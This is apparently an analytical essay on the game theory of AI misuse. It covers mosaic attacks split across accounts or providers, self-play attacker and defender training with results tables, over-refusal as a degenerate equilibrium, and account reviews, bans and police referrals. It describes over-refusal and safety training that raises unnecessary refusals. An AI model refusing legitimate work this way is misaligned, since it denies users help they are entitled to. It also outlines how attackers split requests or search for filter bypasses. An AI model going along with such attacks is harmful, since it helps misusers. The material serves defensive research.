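A misuser might send request A from one account and request B from another. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that a fully coordinated team is no more dangerous than one misuser who can send all the team's prompts. A provider that is safe against that misuser is therefore also safe against the team, and against any group that coordinates less well.

The proof assumes that the provider sees all the team's prompts as one history. If the provider keeps a separate summary for each account, one summary contains only A and the other only B, so both accounts look harmless. The provider can't combine everyone's histories either, because among a million users somebody will always have sent A and somebody else B, and it would have to refuse them all. It needs evidence from account review of which accounts belong together.

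With several providers, it's possible that none has the whole history. If one provider answers A and another receives only B, the second is in the same position as a provider without memory. It can't distinguish the burglar from a tester who needs only B, so it can prevent all harm only by refusing B to everyone.

Providers could share records, but then each would learn about the others' customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Shared records also wouldn't show what a misuser learned from a library book or from an open-weight model running on their own computer. The game's measure of harm depends only on the transcript. A provider that wanted to account for everything a misuser might already know would find far more requests unsafe to answer, including many that legitimate users need.

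### Why refusing everything can be an equilibrium

In the part of the game that deals with misusers, the provider loses 1 if the conversation causes harm and 0 otherwise. A provider that refuses every request never loses anything, so it can't do better by changing its strategy. The misuser can't cause harm whatever he sends, so he has no reason to change his strategy either. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium, even though legitimate users never get an answer.

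La Malfa and colleagues suggest treating safety as a requirement and choosing the most useful policy that meets it. Under further assumptions, the best policy is to use an exact watchman and refuse only when it finds a request unsafe. One assumption is that whenever this policy would refuse a legitimate user, a misuser could reach the same point and would be certain to cause harm if he got an answer. Without that assumption, some refusals might be unnecessary.

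This approach gives safety absolute priority, as if the loss from serving a misuser were infinite. For subjects such as household chemicals, it would make the provider refuse far too many requests.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

The same problem arises in self-play training, where two models improve by competing. An attacker model writes prompts meant to get harmful answers, a defender model responds, and a judge, usually another model, scores the result. Training then adjusts each model to raise its own score. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, which the defender then learns from.

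*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) models this as a zero-sum game in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The paper proves that in equilibrium the defender responds to every prompt in a way the judge classifies as safe. The proof assumes that a refusal scores 0, a harmful answer scores below 0 and a good answer scores above 0. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. If any prompt gave it a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

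A defender that refuses everything also meets this guarantee. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues give the attacker both harmful and harmless requests to rewrite. The defender loses points if it refuses a harmless request, and the attacker gains them. In their tests, this method cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95 per cent for models that already had safety training.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which doesn't help a misuser. They instead reward the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a polite deflection of a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. They also use separate models for the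 two roles, since a model that has learned to write attacks may be unsafe as a defender.

Their judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because models compare responses more reliably than they score them. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two public benchmarks, and the last gives the percentage of harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that the model answered.

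| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 100.0 |
| Zero-sum, one model | 16.8 | 41.1 | 98.4 |
| Non-zero-sum, two models | 4.7 | 8.5 | 94.4 |

Much of the improvement between the last two rows came from how Paulus and colleagues judged responses and updated the models, rather than from the payoffs. When they kept the new payoffs and the separate models but used scores instead of comparisons, attacks succeeded 14.9 per cent of the time on HarmBench and 22.3 per cent on WildJailbreak. Training the attacker also mattered less than one might expect in a game. With an attacker that never improved, the final version's attack success rate rose only from 4.7 to 5.1 per cent on HarmBench, though it doubled to 16.6 per cent on WildJailbreak.

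Paulus and colleagues say that their method slightly reduces the model's willingness to answer harmless prompts. This is accurate for Qwen, but Llama 3.1 went from answering 98.8 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts to 69.9 per cent. With the zero-sum method, it answered a similar 72.8 per cent. On another test of unnecessary refusals, Llama's score improved slightly with Paulus and colleagues' method, so the size of the problem depends a lot on the prompts.

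### What an equilibrium says about a trained model

These guarantees apply at an equilibrium, which training may never reach. Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium if each model's response to every prompt can be set separately. Neural networks don't meet this condition because the same parameters affect responses to many prompts, so improving one response can worsen another. Training also stops after a limited time, and the attacker tries only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

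Experiments with simpler games show that this gap matters. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained new opponents to beat players that had become strong at simulated robotics games through self-play. The opponents won by confusing these players, without being good at the game in general, so the original players can't have been in equilibrium. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) found similar weaknesses in two other games, although some of the players were hard to beat, and in one game the attack worked only when the players could communicate.

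OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained against many defenders at once, so that it wouldn't just learn the quirks of one. The defenders scored well only if they resisted the attack and finished their original task, which discouraged them from refusing everything. OpenAI then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6.

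GPT-Red is mainly meant to find prompt injections, which are instructions that make a model disobey its developer or user. An outsider may plant them in a web page or file that the model reads while working for an innocent user. In that case the user isn't hiding a purpose, so we can learn little about mosaics from the results. Wallace and colleagues also study attacks by users, including attempts to get harmful answers, and some of their training involved several turns.

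OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker of that name succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios from an earlier competition, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the newer GPT-5.6, failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that a user sends. This is an impressive result, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. The robotics experiments suggest a harder test, which is to keep the finished model fixed and train a new attacker against it.

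OpenAI also says that the training left normal capabilities unaffected and didn't work by making the model refuse legitimate requests. The announcement doesn't give refusal rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't check how large a change OpenAI's tests could have missed.

### Fewer successful attacks, more unnecessary refusals

La Malfa and colleagues tried self-play on mosaic attacks with three open-weight models. They left each original model unchanged and trained two small sets of extra parameters, one for attacking and one for defending. The attacks were typically three turns long, which is too short to test whether a defender can remember something from hundreds of turns earlier. The experiments are therefore more a test of the training method than of the theory of memory.

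They also don't establish how many harmful requests a misuser can turn into mosaics. In a separate study, a model tried to split 40,000 harmful requests into pieces, and a second model accepted 38.8 per cent of the results. But the second model checked only whether the pieces together kept the original meaning, not whether each piece was harmless alone, so the real share of mosaics could be lower. A better splitting method could also make it higher.

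The next table compares the original models with the trained defenders, in percentages. The attacker in each case is the original model, which was not trained to attack.

| Model and test | Successful attacks: before | After | Harmless prompts refused: before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 36.2 | 0.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 22.4 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
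| Gemma, AdvBench | 69.9 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

WildJailbreak is the better test of whether the training generalises, because 475 of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests were in the training set, according to an appendix. The paper's main text nevertheless describes both sets as different from the training data. The third model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, improved from 6.0 to 3.8 per cent on WildJailbreak, though it had little room to improve.

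Some of the reduction in successful attacks may come from refusing more requests of every kind. If Gemma had refused an extra 10.5 per cent of conversations at random, the success rate of attacks on it in WildJailbreak would have fallen from 42.1 to about 37.7 per cent, close to the actual 36.2 per cent. Gemma may therefore be refusing more often without being much better at recognising harm. For Qwen, the same calculation gives about 14.6 per cent, twice the actual 7.3 per cent, so Qwen seems to have learned to recognise some harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the model can refuse at any of several turns in a misuser's conversation.

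Whether the training is worthwhile again depends on the base rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, Qwen's training adds about 650 unnecessary refusals for each successful attack it prevents, and Gemma's adds about 1,800. If one in 100 is harmful, the figures fall to about 65 and 180. Test sets like WildJailbreak include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users, though perhaps not security testers, would probably see fewer refusals than this.

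## Account review, bans and deterrence

In most of the games so far, a misuser who fails loses only the answer, so he may as well try again. A provider can change this by reviewing accounts and banning the misusers it finds or reporting them to the police. In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the standard model of this contest, a harsher penalty leads to fewer reviews and no less misuse. A provider can avoid this result by committing to a review rate in advance, and people in laboratory experiments don't follow the equilibrium exactly. But a ban deters a misuser only if he loses something by it, and a new account may be easy to get.

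### From Becker's condition to the inspection game

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the risk of getting caught. In the notation of Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, he offends if

*g* > *cp*,

where *g* is the gain, *c* is the probability of detection and *p* is the punishment.

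Suppose a burglar gains 10 by misusing an account that nobody reviews, but loses 40 if the provider reviews it. The difference between these outcomes, *p*, is 50, so he misuses the account only if the chance of a review is below 10/50, or 20 per cent. If the provider doubles his loss to 80, *p* rises to 90 and the limit falls to 11 per cent. With reviews still at 20 per cent, he would lose 8 on average by misusing the account, so Becker's condition predicts that he will stop.

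The condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but the provider chooses it. In the inspection game, the provider decides whom to review while users decide whether to misuse their accounts. Suppose a review costs the provider 1 and averts a harm of 50 if the account is being misused. If nobody misused their accounts, the provider would stop reviewing them. Users would then start misusing accounts, and the provider would resume reviews. Since neither side can settle on a fixed choice, both randomise.

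In equilibrium, each side's rate leaves the other indifferent. When the provider reviews 20 per cent of accounts, the burglar's expected payoff from misuse is 0. When users misuse 2 per cent of accounts, a review averts an average harm of 1, which equals its cost. In general, the review rate is *g*/*p* and the misuse rate is *k*/*r*, where *k* is the cost of a review and *r* is the harm averted by reviewing a misused account.

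The penalty affects only the review rate. Doubling the penalty from 40 to 80 cuts reviews from 20 to 11 per cent and leaves misuse at 2 per cent. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point in 1989. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) explains that he used the game to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as if he were a fixed risk.

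By the same logic, the provider can reduce misuse by making reviews cheaper or more useful. If automation halves the cost of a review, misuse falls to 1 per cent. If reviews come so late that they prevent a harm of only 10, misuse rises to 10 per cent.

### Committing to a review rate

In this equilibrium the provider loses 1 per account, with 0.2 spent on reviews and 0.8 lost to harm from misusers it doesn't review. Doubling the penalty leaves the total at 1, because the provider spends less on reviews but more misusers escape review, and the added harm equals the savings.

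If the provider commits to reviewing just over 20 per cent of accounts, and users know it, they no longer gain from misuse and stop. The provider then loses only the 0.2 that the reviews cost. A harsher penalty also becomes useful, because it lowers the share of accounts the provider must review to deter misuse to just over 11 per cent. Tsebelis's result therefore depends on the provider being free to cut its reviews when it stops finding misuse.

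Real reviews also make mistakes. The table shows what happens if they detect only half of misuse, and then if they also lead to wrongful bans.

| | Review rate | Misuse without commitment | Loss per account without commitment | Loss per account with commitment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 20% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Penalty doubled | 11% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Reviews detect half of misuse | 40% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.40 |
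| Half detected, some wrongful bans | 41% | 7% | 3.5 | 0.74 |

If reviews catch only half of misuse, the provider must review twice as many accounts to deter the burglar. Each review also prevents half as much harm on average, so the misuse rate doubles if the provider can't commit to a review rate in advance. If reviews caught less than a fifth of misuse, even reviewing every account wouldn't deter him.

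The last row assumes that 2 per cent of reviews of innocent accounts end in a ban, that a wrongly banned user loses 40, and that the provider counts this loss as its own. The provider then loses more by reviewing innocent accounts, so more misuse has to occur before reviews are worthwhile. Wrongful bans also weaken deterrence slightly, because the burglar now risks a ban even if he behaves. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for the misuse rate when an auditor checks an AI model's work during training and the model is the potential offender.

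If commitment deters all misuse, every ban is a mistake. In the last row, the provider would ban about 830 of every 100,000 users.

Harsher penalties could also make reviewers more reluctant to punish. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence was uncertain. They were far more averse to punishing an innocent person than to letting a guilty one go. If a provider's staff felt the same way, a permanent ban might deter fewer people than a suspension because staff would impose it less often.

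### Reviewing flagged accounts

The inspection game assumes that every user would misuse an account if they gained from it. Suppose instead that only 100 of 100,000 users would, and that reviews are again accurate. If all 100 do so, reviewing a random account averts an average harm of 0.05 and costs 1, so the provider reviews nobody. Committing to reviews doesn't help either, because the provider would have to review 20,000 accounts, at a cost of 20,000, to prevent a total harm of 5,000.

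A filter can make reviews worthwhile by narrowing down which accounts to review. The filter in the earlier example flags 90 per cent of misusers and 1 per cent of legitimate users. If the provider commits to reviewing just over 22 per cent of flagged accounts, or about 220 accounts, each misuser faces a 20 per cent chance of review, which is enough to deter him. Without commitment, about 23 of the 100 potential misusers would still misuse their accounts, because a review is worth its cost only once 2 per cent of flagged accounts are harmful, and it takes about 23 misusers to reach that level.

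This also shows how an inaccurate filter can still deter misuse. A flag only has to justify reviewing the account, not a refusal or a ban. But if disguises reduced the detection rate to 50 per cent, the provider would have to review 40 per cent of flagged accounts to deter misuse. At a detection rate below 20 per cent, even reviewing every flagged account wouldn't be enough.

### What people do in the laboratory

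Rauhut and Junker tested the inspection game on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and two inspectors each watched one of them. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check for a theft and received 10 if there had been one. Thieves who were caught were fined 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Rauhut and Junker reversed the order in half the sessions to separate the effect of the fine from that of practice.

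The higher fine reduced both inspections and theft, and seemed to affect theft more. In theory, it should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left theft at 50 per cent. Inspectors checked more often than predicted when the fine was high and less often when it was low. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are worse at strategic reasoning than the theory assumes. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same pattern and finds that people learn slowly in this game. But it has the same number of participants and a matching design, so it probably isn't an independent test.

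The theory also predicts that a bigger reward for inspectors will reduce theft without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this on 200 people. Theft fell as predicted, but inspections rose. In both experiments, people responded to their opponent's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own.

These results suggest that a provider can deter some misusers with harsher penalties, even without commitment. But the participants played for small sums and learned after every round whether an inspector had checked. A misuser with a new account knows much less about the risk he faces.

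Ishikawa and Fontanari offer another explanation of why penalties matter. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy more successful members of their own group. In a very large population, crime and inspection rates rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In a smaller one, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour, which is more likely to be crime if the penalty is high. Light penalties, only a little larger than the gain from crime, also work well, while moderate ones work worst.

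The penalty stops mattering if there are very few inspectors for each citizen, as there would be at a provider with millions of users. A small group changes its behaviour quickly, so if crime is initially too rare to make inspections worthwhile, all the inspectors stop inspecting and crime takes over. Nobody can start inspecting again because the model only lets people copy what someone else is already doing. This outcome seems less likely in practice because a provider's managers could order more reviews.

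### Making the commitment credible

Once reviews stop finding misuse, the provider will be tempted to cut them. It can make its promise to keep reviewing accounts harder to break by signing long-term contracts with reviewers, or by letting an outside auditor check how many reviews take place. It should also avoid paying reviewers by the number of misusers they catch, since successful deterrence would leave them with no income.

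A provider's promise to review accounts at a given rate deters misusers only if they know about it. Anyone can read that the penalty for misuse is a ban, but outsiders can't see the review rate. Suppose a 25 per cent rate would deter a misuser and a 5 per cent rate would not. If the rate is 25 per cent but he believes it is 5, he will try anyway, and the review may catch him but won't have deterred him.

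A fixed number of reviews can be worse than a fixed probability of review. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic game by Dresher, in which an inspector must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The other player can count the inspections and violates the rules at most once. The paper also covers a version in which the inspector commits to a strategy first.

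Suppose the provider reviews each account once every two months, and the burglar can tell when the review has happened. If it comes in the first month, he can safely misuse the account in the second. The provider's best plan is to hold the review in the first month with probability one in six, which still leaves him an average gain of about 1.7. If the provider instead gave every account a separate 20 per cent chance of review each month, his average gain from misuse would be zero in either month. This would also take an average of only 0.4 reviews per account over the two months, instead of one. Hiding whether a review has taken place would solve the problem too, because he could never be sure that the review was over.

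### Dividing scarce reviewers among subjects

In the models so far, every misuser wants the same thing. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources protects several targets of different value. The defender commits to a random pattern of protection, and the attacker observes the probabilities before choosing a target. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) note in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security services have used such games to plan patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and to assign US air marshals.

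Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts that ask about fraud and 1,000 that ask about sabotage, and its staff can review 400 of them. A misuser gains 10 from fraud or 30 from sabotage if nobody reviews his account, and loses 40 if somebody does. Fraud causes a harm of 50 and sabotage a harm of 500. To deter both, the provider would have to review 20 per cent of the first group and 43 per cent of the second, or about 630 accounts, which is more than it can manage.

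If the provider divides the reviews evenly, fraud is worth nothing to the misuser and sabotage is worth 16, so he chooses sabotage and the average harm is 400. The provider does much better by reviewing about 7 per cent of the fraud group and slightly more than 33 per cent of the sabotage group. This doesn't deter him, but it makes fraud worth slightly more to him than sabotage, so he chooses fraud, which is less harmful, and the average harm falls to about 47.

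This example assumes that the misuser can switch purposes and knows the review rates. Kim and colleagues, who propose such games for AI oversight, accept that full knowledge is unrealistic but defend it as a cautious assumption, since a policy that works when attackers know part of it should also work when they know less. Their proposal covers checking training data for sabotage, assigning reviewers to test models in different fields, and deciding which model should handle which task. It doesn't cover the review of user accounts, though the problem of dividing reviewers is similar. They present no experiments and note that the payoffs would be hard to estimate.

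Automated checks on individual prompts also use scarce resources. *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) models a provider that decides which prompts to send through a detector before they reach the main model. The provider doesn't know which users are malicious. It updates its beliefs using earlier results and each prompt's similarity to known harmful and harmless ones, and it keeps adding checks until another would use too many resources.

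In a test with 20 simulated users, four of them malicious, this method reduced the average delay for legitimate users by about 16 per cent compared with no detection. It also reduced the use of graphics processors by about 18 per cent, because the main model didn't have to answer the prompts that the detector blocked. The provider's payoff doesn't include the harm an answer might do. The malicious users also send harmful prompts at random, whatever the risk of detection, so the game can't show whether checks deter anyone. In the inspection game, checks would deter misuse. If each check reduced the provider's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the equilibrium rate of misuse would fall from 2 to 0.2 per cent.

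### What developers disclose about bans

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The figures come from *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the page *System Trust and Reporting*. The number of appeals for the second half of 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign that repeats Anthropic's data.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
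|---|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't mean that misuse did. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists several reasons for a ban, including opening an account from a country the company doesn't serve. The published totals don't separate these users from people who wanted help with something harmful. In 2025, the explanation beside the totals mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 editions add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

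Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, which was 11 per cent of those appealed and 0.4 per cent of all bans. If it decided every appeal correctly, the share of mistaken bans was probably between these two figures, because some innocent users don't appeal, and users who appeal are more likely to be innocent than users who don't. In the second half of 2025, it reversed about 3 per cent of the bans that users appealed.

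In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI reports banning a group of accounts that promoted a fake research institute. Case reports like this explain how a campaign worked, but they cover only the cases the company found and chose to publish.

Some penalties increase with repeated misuse. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI will first warn users it flags for seeking sexual material involving children and suspend their access for 24 hours. Further violations can lead to a longer restriction, a closed account and a report to the police. A mild first penalty does less harm when the flag is wrong, but it also lets a misuser make a first attempt with little to lose. The threat of harsher penalties matters to him only if he plans to keep the account.

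### Referrals to the police

A report to the police can have far worse consequences for a misuser than losing an account. OpenAI made over 200 such reports between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says that it contacts the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and that trained staff review automated flags in context. A user doesn't have to name a target, a method and a time to meet this standard.

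OpenAI also says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, it hasn't said how many led to arrests or how the number compares with earlier periods. One case it cites involves a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The authorities held him for 54 days and then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI passed on the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the referral may have prevented a murder, but the possibility of being referred didn't deter him from discussing his plans with ChatGPT.

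A ban alone may do little about a user who is planning violence. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news report on evidence given to a British public inquiry, describes a former student who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had suspended her account in June 2025 over repeated questions about gun violence but didn't tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. She killed herself after the attack, and penalties may not deter someone who expects to die.

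Referrals for violence are separate from reports of child sexual abuse material, which are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Adding these to the police referrals would give a poor measure of how often the company reports dangerous users.

### When a banned user can open another account

The burglar in the example loses 40 if the provider reviews his account. That might be realistic if he has paid for a long subscription or fears arrest, but a ban may only mean he has to open another account. If he loses only 2 by being banned, the provider has to review more than 83 per cent of accounts to deter him. If reviews detect only half of misuse, even reviewing every account won't deter him, because he would still gain 4 on average from each attempt. If he kept opening accounts until one escaped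 detection, he would expect to gain 8 in total.

A legitimate user who is banned by mistake may lose much more than someone banned for misuse. A tester who relies on one account for her work could lose her saved projects and miss a deadline, while a burglar who expects a ban keeps nothing important in his account.

Providers try to make replacement accounts harder to use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. If reviews were accurate and these measures raised the cost of a new account from 2 to 20, the review rate needed for deterrence would fall from 83 to 33 per cent. Checking identity before granting access could raise the cost further.

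A ban also can't stop a misuser from using another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that misusers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Losing one account might delay an operation without ending it.

### Why ban counts don't measure deterrence

Suppose 2,000 of a provider's 100,000 users are willing to misuse their accounts, and the other figures are as in the original example. If the provider commits to reviewing 10 per cent of accounts, misuse is worth the risk, so all 2,000 attempt it and the provider bans about 200. At 19 per cent, misuse is still just worth the risk, so all 2,000 attempt it and the provider bans about 380. At 21 per cent, nobody attempts it and the provider bans no one. The number of bans therefore rises with the review rate until the rate is high enough to deter misuse, then falls to zero.

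Zero bans could also mean that the provider had stopped reviewing accounts, or that misusers had found disguises its reviewers couldn't recognise. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the provider reviewed, how it chose them, how often its reviewers missed misuse in tests, and how many banned users came back. Neither Anthropic's totals nor OpenAI's case reports include this information.

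OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, the company hasn't committed to publishing particular figures, such as the number of bans. One useful figure would be the rate of misuse in a random sample of accounts before and after the company announced more frequent reviews. A fall in that rate would be consistent with deterrence, but also with users disguising their misuse better or moving it elsewhere.

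## The cost of finding a weakness and the speed of repair

The games so far assume that misusers can readily disguise their intent. In practice, a misuser who wants reliable help must first find a method that keeps getting past the filter, and the provider may find and repair the same weakness before he does. In a model of this race, the provider can deter him by finding weaknesses faster, repairing them faster, or both. Researchers have estimated that the search costs only a few hundred dollars for some leading language models. Even a high cost may not deter misuse, though, because one person can find a method and share it with thousands.

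### A race to find the same weakness

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider one weakness that both sides are looking for. The provider first decides how much to invest in testing and repair. The misuser observes this and chooses how hard to search. The model uses these quantities:

- *a* is the misuser's search effort, and each unit of it costs him *c*.
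- *r* is how quickly a unit of effort finds the weakness.
- *v* is what he gains per month while his method works.
- *m* is how quickly the provider finds and removes the weakness before he exploits it.
- *μ* is how quickly the provider repairs it once he has started.

The last two are rates, so *m* = 2 means that the provider needs half a month on average. The misuser wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), and his method then lasts for an average of 1/*μ* months. His expected net gain is

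(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

Each extra unit of effort adds less to his chance of winning than the one before, so if the first small amount isn't worth its cost, no amount is. Near zero, effort adds *r*/*m* per unit to his chance of winning, which is worth *vr*/(*mμ*) to him. His best effort is therefore zero if

*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*.

Suppose *v* is 4 and *r*, *c*, *m* and *μ* are all 1. The right side is 4 and the left side is 1, so a burglar searches. He does best with one unit of effort, winning half of all races for an average net gain of 1. The provider can deter him by raising *m* to 4, raising *μ* to 4, or raising both to 2.

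Discovery and repair can substitute for each other because the burglar's reward depends on his chance of winning times how long his method lasts. If an extra unit of either rate costs the provider the same, raising both to 2 is cheapest because it takes two extra units instead of three.

The choice between faster discovery and faster repair matters more to victims if the provider does not do enough to deter the burglar. Doubling either rate cuts his chance of winning the race from 50 to 29 per cent. But the average time he spends exploiting the weakness, counting lost races as zero, falls from 0.5 months to 0.29 with faster discovery and to 0.15 with faster repair.

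### Why better testing can provoke more attacks

Faster discovery doesn't always make the burglar search less. The table keeps *μ* at 1 and changes only the provider's discovery rate.

| Discovery rate *m* | Burglar's best effort | His chance of winning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

In this model, an attacker can win the race to find a weakness with little effort when the provider's testing is slow. He works harder as testing gets faster, and his effort always peaks when he and the provider are equally likely to win. Beyond that point, winning takes so much effort that he starts to give up. His chance of winning falls throughout, so a provider that improves its testing and then sees more attempts on its filter shouldn't conclude that the testing has failed. Faster repair never increases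 his effort, because it only makes winning less valuable.

Full deterrence may still cost more than it saves. Suppose the provider loses 8 for each month of exploitation. Deterring the burglar is then its best policy only if an extra unit of discovery costs at most 1 or an extra unit of repair costs at most 0.25. If a unit of discovery costs 1.5 and a unit of repair costs 2, the provider should raise *m* to about 1.09 and *μ* to about 1.63, and accept that the burglar will win a third of the time.

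The model assumes that the burglar knows how quickly the provider makes repairs, which outsiders can't easily observe. The repair time also has to include the time it takes the provider to notice that the method is being used. If a good disguise stretches the total from one month to four, *μ* falls to 0.25, and the discovery rate needed for deterrence rises from 4 to 16. The model leaves out legitimate users, so a repair counts as a complete success even if it makes the filter refuse more testers.

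### Whether repairs can catch up

Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a provider can repair all of a filter's many weaknesses. It can if the number of possible attacks is finite, every unrepaired attack has at least some fixed chance of being discovered in each round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 possible attacks and a chance of at least 5 per cent per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of repairing every weakness.

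The time this takes depends heavily on how far each repair generalises. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair stops only the attack that prompted it, the provider needs about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 20 families of 50 and each repair stops a whole family, the provider needs about 72. The result of the capacity game also depended mainly on how much a defence against one disguise helps against others.

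The guarantee weakens if new attacks keep appearing, for example because the model can read longer inputs or use more tools. The provider may eventually repair every attack and still have at least one unrepaired at any given time, and a misuser needs only one. A later update can also undo an earlier repair. Majumdar and Chavan suggest testing each update against a growing collection of old attacks and harmless requests. The harmless requests prevent a filter from passing by blocking everything.

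### A search that hides nothing

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a misuser's search for a weakness as a tree of prompts and responses. The provider accepts, refuses or redirects each prompt, and the misuser sees the response before choosing his next one. He gets 1 if he obtains harmful content and 0 if he doesn't, and the provider loses whatever he gains. Working backwards from the last turn can show that a redirection that looked safe was a mistake because it gave the misuser an opening later.

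This is a game of perfect information, meaning both players know everything that has happened and neither has a private type. The provider knows it faces a misuser, so it could refuse every prompt. The game therefore helps explain how a misuser searches, but it can't help a provider decide whether the person searching is a misuser or a tester.

The tree has far too many branches to check, so Han and Zhu sample it with a method from robot route planning. Their defender simulates an attacker's search around the current conversation and blocks the dangerous branches it finds. Blocking one prompt achieves little if many similar ones succeed. If 30 per cent of nearby variations work, a misuser who tries them at random needs about three attempts on average. If the defender reduces that share to 1 per cent, the misuser needs about 100, which would make *r* smaller in the discovery race. But a misuser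 who learns from each refusal can do better than random, and he can move to a part of the tree that the defender hasn't examined.

### Secrecy and who finds the flaw first

A provider that hides how its filter works might slow misusers down, but it also makes the filter harder for well-meaning researchers to test. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model this trade-off with hackers who choose which system to examine and face an entry cost only if the system is closed. Honest hackers report a flaw if they find it first, while malicious ones exploit it. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to accept the entry cost.

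Suppose two equally skilled hackers each have a 10 per cent chance of being malicious. A flaw is worth 10 to a malicious hacker and 4 to an honest one, and examining the closed system costs 3. A hacker who examines a system alone always finds its flaw, and two who examine the same system are equally likely to find it first. In equilibrium, malicious hackers choose the closed system and honest ones choose the open system. There is therefore a 19 per cent chance that a malicious hacker finds the closed system's flaw, and no chance that one finds the open system's.

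Secrecy would work in this example if the entry cost were 6, because nobody would examine the closed system. Park and Park's theorem for two hackers excludes such cases by assuming that a malicious hacker values a flaw at twice the entry cost or more.

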